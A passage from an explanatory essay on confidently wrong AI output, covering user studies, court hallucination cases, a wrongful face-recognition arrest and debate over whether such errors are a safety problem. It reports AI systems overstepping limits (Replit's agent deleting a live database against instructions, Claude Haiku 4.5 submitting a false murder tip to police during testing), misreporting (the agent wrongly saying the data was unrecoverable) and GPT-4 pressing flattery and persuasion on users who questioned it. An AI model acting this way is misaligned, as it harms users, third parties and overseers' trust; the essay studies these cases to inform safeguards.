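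In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants. They also did much better than the others when answering without the assistant, so the rewards and feedback seem to have made them think harder in general. Wrong advice still lowered their score by about 19 points, compared with 12 points for the others. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one puzzle without the assistant, but it doesn't suggest that the rewards and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

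### Questioning the model

A user who doubts an answer may ask the model to justify it. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this (Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*). The 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasion tactics in GPT-4's responses.

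When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals to its own credibility. Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, possibly because the smaller figure covers only those who tried to check the output.

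These findings describe what the model wrote and don't measure how many consultants it persuaded. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. Newer models may respond differently, though a model that abandoned right answers whenever a user objected would be no easier to check.

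The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat does not depend on that dispute. The same model produces both the answer and the defence of it, so the defence is little independent evidence that the answer is right. A consultant who looks up a sales figure in the company's accounts gets much better evidence than one who asks GPT-4 whether it is sure.

### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject advice that would have helped them, as some volunteers did in the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of "algorithm aversion" found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

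In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 scored higher on its own. Wu and colleagues found that 101 US doctors did better with access to the newer GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they often left out valuable recommendations and still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. When they used the chatbot, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. If the missing recommendations had been included, the combined answers would have scored higher than either the doctors or the AI alone.

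*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in one experiment. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The doctors failed to adopt correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had started with a wrong answer (36%). They gave up their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong (35%). The rates are almost the same, but ignoring good advice was the more common mistake because the assistant was usually right. Which mistake was more harmful depends on what each wrong answer would have meant for a patient.

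### What helps people catch errors

A useful remedy has to make people reject more wrong advice but not more correct advice. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to do this, because it applies equally to every answer.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating colour-coded like a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, so the display improved their decisions.

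The trial didn't test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. The ratings also came from three other language models, so the result does not show that ChatGPT's own statements of confidence would have worked. Other models may easily detect a planted error, but if they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, they could give a wrong answer a green light.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the assistant's sources gave doctors useful information about whether its answer was right. The assistant was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% when most did not. When doctors started with a wrong answer and the assistant was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it in the sources and 34% of the time if they did not.

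Doctors were also more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one. They kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Everyone saw citations, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed to the overall improvement.

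Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The single diagnosis and the list brought no significant improvement. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was right. With the other two formats, they followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time.

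GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so some of the benefit may have come from better answers. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. It still had an advantage when they analysed all the cases and adjusted for errors in the advice.

Other kinds of explanation have done less well. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong advice. A rise in reported trust is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has helped.

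Simply giving people more time may not make them more critical of an AI's answer. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with no time limit followed wrong advice 75% of the time, compared with 72% for those who had 30 seconds per puzzle. Having people write down their own answer before they see the AI's is a stronger measure.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors do better if they give their own answer before seeing the AI's, using 70 US doctors and a customized GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering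 first therefore showed no advantage here, where the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors, but it might help more with a less accurate system.

In the group that answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the doctors consulted the AI. Yet nearly all participants in both AI groups said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses.

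The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. A human second reader might be influenced in the same way, so a hospital that wants an independent opinion should ask for it before sharing the first one.

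The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the training reduced the damage.

Feedback from experience is not a dependable remedy either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as either more or less sensitive to a medicine. Both groups of patients responded equally well, but the doctors struggled to learn this from the results. They had to notice a pattern across many patients, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants found out immediately whether each answer was right. A doctor in an ordinary clinic may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and sometimes never finds out.

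## How errors turn into harm and who answers for them

The harm done by a system's mistakes depends on how many people use it, how often it is wrong, how many of the mistakes someone catches, and what the rest cost:

harm = *N* × *e* × *u* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of uses, *e* is the error rate, *u* is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and *c* is the average harm from an uncaught error. Accuracy benchmarks estimate only *e*.

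Harm can grow even as a system improves. In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant answers a million questions a year and gets 10% of them wrong, and staff miss 20% of the errors. The company then switches to an assistant that gets only 2% wrong. Because staff now rarely find errors, they check less and miss 80% of them. They also ask the assistant five times as many questions. The number of missed errors rises from 20,000 a year to 80,000.

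| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of errors not caught | 20% | 80% |
| Uncaught errors | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 questions | 20 | 16 |

The number of uncaught errors quadruples, although each answer is slightly safer to rely on than before. To keep the total at 20,000 with this much use and this little checking, the company would need an error rate of 0.5%.

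This result depends heavily on the assumption about how many errors the staff catch. The lower error rate exactly offsets the extra use, so the total number of errors stays the same. If the staff still caught 80% of them, the number of uncaught errors would not change. If they caught 60%, it would double. The company may still be better off, because it gets 4.9 million right answers instead of 900,000. Whether that is worth 60,000 more uncaught errors depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it.

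The harm an error does depends partly on how long it goes uncorrected and whether anyone can reverse it. Both varied widely in the cases below.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced some of the best records of AI errors, because judges explain in writing what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-invented material in court filings. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

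The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm US$5,000, mainly because they had defended the fakes instead of correcting them.

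Lawyers on either side can catch an invented case by looking it up. In 2025, the city of Cleveland told a federal court that a brief filed against it cited four cases that did not exist. The lawyer who wrote the brief responded with 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The court ordered her to pay US$7,500. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely for this and other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

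However, opposing lawyers cannot be relied on to catch these errors. In *Dec v. Mullin*, they missed two non-existent cases and a false quotation in an appeal brief. The court said this gave it pause, but it placed the duty to verify on the lawyer who files the document (Greenberg Traurig, *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear*, 2026).

The damage is usually repairable if someone finds the error before the judge rules. The judge can ignore the bad citations or let the party file again. The Louisiana judge who fined the lawyer over seven bad quotations still granted part of his motion. But by then the other side has already spent time and money looking for cases that don't exist.

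Errors take longer to correct when they are in the court's own order. A law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used an AI tool on a temporary order that blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, quoted invented passages of the law, and relied on statements from made-up people. The judge called the mistakes clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled a later injunction and sent the case to a different judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

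Most of the penalties are modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. Of these, 116 (about one in five) recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment. The median payment was US$3,000 and the largest about US$110,000, though these figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Many other entries record only a warning. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem at once.

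### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a photograph with a large collection of others and returns possible matches. In spring 2025, a woman used false identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI's software, which returned a picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

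US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, and prosecutors dropped all the charges on 24 December, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

Even a correct match would only have shown whose face was on the card. Fargo's then police chief later admitted that officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026).

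The police could have caught the error. West Fargo's police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because they had no other evidence. Lipps's lawsuit alleges that the Fargo detective did not review her travel or bank records and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage lacked. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), although in March 2026 the city acknowledged errors in the investigation.

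Clearview says that its software provides leads. But the lawsuit alleges that Fargo police presented the match as a positive identification and did not say that nobody had verified it. If so, the judge who signed the warrant was not told that the match was only a lead. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, also treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

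Dropping the charges did not undo the harm to Lipps, who says she had lost her home, car and belongings by the time she left jail. She is seeking US$10 million from the city and its police.

### Errors that nobody reviewed

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Ten journalists who asked the chatbot the same question got wrong answers that differed from one another, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

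City officials could have found these errors before the launch by checking the chatbot's answers against the city's rules. Business owners were much less able to notice them, since they were asking about rules they didn't know. The city could correct the chatbot but could not easily trace everyone who had acted on its advice. A waiter whose employer kept some of the tips might never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

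Agents can do damage before anyone reads what they have written. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes without permission. No one reviewed the agent's command before it ran, so only a technical barrier could have stopped the deletion. Replit later separated development databases from live ones.

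The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. This was also wrong. He restored the database with Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. In its response to the US government, Princeton University calls such undo functions especially important where an agent's output takes effect without human approval.

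The damage may also depend on luck. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model submitted a false tip, written as if by someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page did not describe a suspect.

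Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Its staff could have prevented the tip with a stricter rule or a copy of the page that was not connected to the police. They found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

By then, the tip had spent more than two months in a spam folder. Officials did not explain why it went there, so it is unclear whether the filter detected anything suspicious. A person would normally have reviewed the tip before anyone acted on it, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, but the reviewer could not easily have known that the witness did not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effect of this and similar cases as minimal. The police accepted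 that their safeguards had limited the impact but called the delay in finding and reporting the tip unacceptable.

### What incident records can show

These cases show how a kind of failure happens but not how often, because nobody counts the uses that went well. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests that followed a face-recognition match. Sixteen in 10,000 searches would be a failure rate a thousand times higher than 16 in 10 million.

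Reporting is also uneven. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the court database misses cases: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database were from the United States, according to Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is especially strong because court information is more accessible there, so the US share probably reflects that access as well as where mistakes happen.

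Records often omit the AI system involved. Of the 587 US entries about lawyers, 466 do not name the AI tool, so the database is weak evidence about which products are safest. Some police officers deliberately leave AI out of their notes, according to a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. A defendant may then never learn that AI played a part in the arrest.

News coverage also affects which errors become widely known, since journalists choose stories that are striking and easy to explain. The false murder tip made national news although no investigator ever read it, while a story about a shop owner who paid the wrong tax after asking a chatbot probably would not. The tip became public because Anthropic looked for such incidents and published what it found, so a company that never looks may appear to have a better record.

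Even a falling count is hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and thinks the total is not large, all things considered.

Part of the decline may reflect a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but contained only 117 for the whole fourth quarter. At least 33 of the new entries must therefore have been decisions from earlier quarters, and the totals for recent quarters will probably rise as more cases are found.

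The count also includes only errors that somebody caught after a lawyer had filed them. If better models led lawyers and judges to check less, the number of recorded errors could fall while the number of undetected errors rose. Invented cases are also easier to find than misdescriptions of real ones.

Princeton University's response recommends a reporting system like the one in aviation, where staff can report mistakes anonymously in a standard format. This would capture more of the errors that people notice but currently don't report. Investigators would still have to check a random sample of apparently successful tasks to find errors that everyone missed.

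### Lawyers and doctors

The law influences who bears the consequences of an uncaught error, and so how much reason people have to check. Lawyers are responsible for everything they file, however it was produced. A US appeals court fined two lawyers US$15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements, and said that a lawyer must have personally "read and verified" every citation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*.

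This duty applies even when no one is physically injured or loses money, so the court can punish a lawyer for citing an invented case that did not affect the outcome. A client who loses money through a lawyer's negligence can also sue. The suspended Cleveland lawyer owed two clients US$625,000 for mishandling a roof dispute that had nothing to do with AI.

These duties protect people only if they have a lawyer. In the October data, 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59%, concerned people who represented themselves. If they lose an argument because a chatbot invented a case, they have no lawyer to hold responsible.

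Doctors have a similar duty to use their own judgement. A US patient can sue a doctor whose care fell below that of a reasonably careful colleague, and following a software recommendation is not in itself a defence. But a malpractice claim normally requires an injury. If a doctor signs an AI-written note with an invented symptom and nobody acts on it, the patient can ask for a correction but will usually have no claim for damages. A medical board could still discipline the doctor for carelessness.

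### Companies that deploy chatbots

The loss in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a tribunal in British Columbia in 2024, was purely financial. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

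Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page of its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

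Princeton University's response says the Air Canada case established that companies are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. This overstates the ruling, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The reasoning also depends on a company giving wrong information about its own services to a customer who reasonably relied on it. Someone who got a wrong answer about Air Canada's fares from a general chatbot would have a harder case against the chatbot's developer, which has nothing to do with the airline's policy.

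### European accuracy and liability rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The Article sets no minimum, so regulators and standards bodies will have to decide what level is appropriate for a given use.

The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

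Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, whether or not their errors could cause physical injury. The Act lists software that helps a judge research the law as high-risk, but generally not the same software used in a lawyer's office. An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it a legal question. Regulators enforce Article 15, which gives an injured person no right to compensation.

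Article 14 of the Act deals more directly with uncaught errors. It requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. A check like that might have prevented Lipps's arrest. But EU or national law can exempt the police if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

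The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and data loss. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, so a business could not claim if an agent deleted its customer database. It also excludes purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

The directive might not cover even an injury caused by a wrong answer, because it treats software, but not information, as a product. A 2021 case under the previous rules concerned an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the printed paper. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's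 false answer is a fault in the software or only bad information.

Someone in the EU who loses money through a chatbot's mistake will have to rely mainly on national contract, consumer or negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

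## Whether confident errors are a safety problem in their own right

The argument that confident errors are a safety problem in their own right has three premises. First, safety concerns serious harm from a system's operation, whatever the cause. Second, confident errors cause such harm to people who cannot detect them. Third, preventing human extinction or loss of control over AI would not remove that harm. If all three are true, work on confident errors is safety work even if it does not reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

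The conclusion is modest. It doesn't make confident errors as important as extinction, and it doesn't turn every wrong answer into a safety problem.

### What counts as safety

Researchers have used the word "safety" both broadly and narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. The definition sets no minimum scale and does not require the system to have a motive, so it can cover a sepsis tool that misses a patient it was supposed to catch.

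*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense, with a focus on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Yet one of its examples of a harmful side effect is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Small accidents often appear in this literature as models of large ones, which leaves open whether they also matter in their own right.

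*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted inputs that a system misclassifies. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that resist correction, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and software. They do not dismiss existential risk, but they worry that defining the field by it will exclude researchers and make people who doubt the risk resist safety measures.

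The review's method favoured a broad result. It searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of work on robustness, and it left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. It also dropped papers specific to one application, which would exclude many studies of narrow tools. The review shows that the broad sense of safety is well established, but not how common it is across the field.

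The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed reliability problems under "risks from malfunctions", the same heading as loss of control. People use the word "safety" in a similarly broad way for other technology. Car safety includes brake failures, even though a brake failure can't cause a global catastrophe.

The broad sense of "safety" still needs a limit on which harms are serious enough to count. Air Canada's chatbot cost a customer C$650.88, and if that were a safety failure, almost any bad purchase would be one too. Death, injury, wrongful imprisonment and the loss of a home or livelihood are clearer cases. Engineers have traditionally concentrated on physical harm, so including jail or bankruptcy is a choice, but an easy one to defend. Most people would rather break an arm than spend 108 days in jail, as Angela Lipps did after a wrong face-recognition match.

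The Lipps case also shows why the premise needs the words "whatever the cause". Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of those categories with real cases to look for problems that such frameworks miss. In her case, the software returned a similar face, as its makers intended, and much of the failure was in what the police did next.

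### Reliability and safety are different properties

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that a system can be reliable and unsafe, or unreliable and safe. Face-recognition software that returns lookalikes as specified is reliable, but it becomes dangerous when police treat the lookalikes as suspects. Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand was an unreliable way to get a result because it rejected so many images, but sending those patients to a specialist was fairly safe.

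This is a good objection to inferring danger directly from an error rate. It is weaker against arguments about confident errors, because these come without a warning, which is one of the things that can make an unreliable system safe. A clinic can plan for images that the tool rejects, but it has no such plan for a diseased eye that the tool passes as healthy.

Leveson's distinction also affects where to look for a remedy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recommend methods from system safety, the branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex systems. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a harmless state, a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold, and reversible actions let people undo its mistakes, all without making the model more accurate.

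### Whether confident errors cause serious harm

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes people harmed by systems that did not work. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening tool gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record, which kept him out of low-income housing. He and his 9-year-old daughter lived in a small motel room for nearly a year.

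Raji and colleagues examined 283 incidents in which the technology itself had failed, drawn from a database of more than 800. They sorted the causes into four groups: impossible tasks (such as judging criminality from a face), engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

Russell knew that he had not committed fraud, and Jackson could tell that the arrest record was wrong, but the people who relied on the output missed the errors. The premise should therefore be that confident errors cause serious harm when the person relying on them does not catch them. The victim is often somebody else, who can see the error but has no power to correct it.

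Some people who miss an error could have found it with more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. People who miss errors for these reasons share the blame, but that does not reduce the harm to third parties.

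When a tool fails to give a warning, the harm depends on what would have happened without the tool. A sepsis patient whose alert never goes off may be no worse off than a patient in a hospital with no alerts. The tool does harm if staff trust it and watch patients less closely, or if the hospital has given up a better method. The same report cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months of the introduction of AI support. This is only one study, but it shows how a tool could leave people less able to make up for its failures.

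The incidents show that confident errors have ruined lives, but not how often. Those that Raji and colleagues collected date from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT. The evidence of serious harm from language models is thinner, consisting largely of court sanctions, a deleted database and experiments in which wrong advice made doctors worse at diagnosing written cases. Real patients have very likely been affected too, but a trial with fictitious patients can't show that.

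### Whether preventing loss of control would remove the harm

If governments banned every more advanced AI system, narrow tools would still make confident errors. A sepsis model, for example, produces a risk score and cannot escape anyone's control, and hospitals would keep receiving the same scores under such a ban.

General-purpose assistants are less straightforward. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents, calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano gave essentially the same definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), where his example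 of a misaligned system was one that wants to fill the future with paperclips.

Under this definition, a perfectly aligned assistant could still invent a court case or misstate a drug dose. Christiano excludes such errors because a broader definition would include problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need very different techniques. His distinction therefore supports the claim that the two concerns are separate.

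An assistant that was really trying to help would mention any doubt it had, so solving alignment should remove confident errors in which the model has some internal sign of uncertainty but doesn't express it. It would not remove errors that come without that sign. In the experiments on Google's Gemma model, internal confidence only weakly predicted whether an answer was right, so many errors would have gone unmarked even if the model had expressed every doubt it had.

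### Markets and courts

Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies that develop and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, with regulation to fill the gaps. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads its competitors in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. If market forces and regulation can prevent accidents this way, confident errors might be product defects that need no special attention from safety researchers.

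A defect can be both a product problem and a safety problem. Faulty brakes, for example, concern the manufacturer, the courts and the road safety regulator. It matters more whether the defect would come to light through markets and courts, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain when it doesn't. Garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies in the United States once competed by neglecting safety, because customers and workers could not easily judge it and the consequences fell on other people. Social media companies face less pressure than carmakers because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product.

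Many confident errors resemble the harms of social media in that they are harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves wreckage and witnesses. A tenant who drops a valid claim because a chatbot misstated the law may never discover the mistake, and so will neither sue nor switch to a better chatbot. Gaps in liability law make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore compatible with treating confident errors as a safety problem, as long as someone identifies the gaps that regulation has to fill.

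Better models may reduce the problem. If people don't respond by using them more or checking their output less, confident errors could become a minor product-safety issue. The argument doesn't depend on these errors remaining a large problem forever.

### The cost of a wider word

Researchers who put existential risk first can accept all three premises and still object to calling confident errors a safety problem, because they are concerned about how people divide money and attention. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives, even without counting people not yet born, and few projects to improve a medical chatbot could match that.

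The calculation depends on the one-in-a-million figure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements could settle whether it would. If the risk from misalignment turned out to be zero, the 8,000 lives would drop out of the calculation. But a risk that might be zero might also be large, so the uncertainty is a reason to study the risk rather than ignore it.

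It is also unclear how much the two kinds of work compete. A hospital statistician who checks a sepsis model would probably not otherwise study how to control superintelligence, but regulators and journalists have limited time to divide between the two. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect a broader definition of safety to attract more funding and support for the whole field. They don't test this in their review, and the fear that a broader definition would have the opposite effect is just as untested. Narayanan and Kapoor say transparency helps with both problems, but they think other policies help with one and worsen the other. For example, making powerful models widely available could help society withstand ordinary misuse but make a dangerous system harder to contain.

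Another problem with defining "safety" broadly enough to include factual accuracy is that a company can present a new model's lower error rate as progress on safety, even if its methods for controlling more capable systems have not improved. This is a good reason to report the two kinds of progress separately, but it does not justify denying that a wrongful arrest or a missed diagnosis is a matter of safety.

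### Unreliability as protection against loss of control

Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that people who fear that AI will work too well take for granted that it works at all. They called worries about loss of control premature. That argument is much weaker in late 2026, when AI systems have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. It also depends on treating competence as a single quantity, when a system can be capable enough to do damage in one field and too unreliable to trust in another.

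Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important decisions before anyone gives it power over important ones. A robot that ignored traffic laws because its owner wanted paperclips as quickly as possible would, they say, be shut down and redesigned immediately. But gradual adoption protects people only from failures that somebody notices along the way, and their own essay describes Epic's sepsis tool, whose weaknesses came to light only after hospitals had adopted it.

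*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that there is a gap between capability and reliability but objects to using it to play down AI's likely impact.

### Random errors and wrong goals

Another claimed link concerns the form that failures take. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They ran models many times on the same tasks and split the error into two parts:

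error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers then calculated the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. If a system has a chance *q* of answering a question correctly,

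bias² = (1 − *q*)²

variance = *q*(1 − *q*)

error = 1 − *q*

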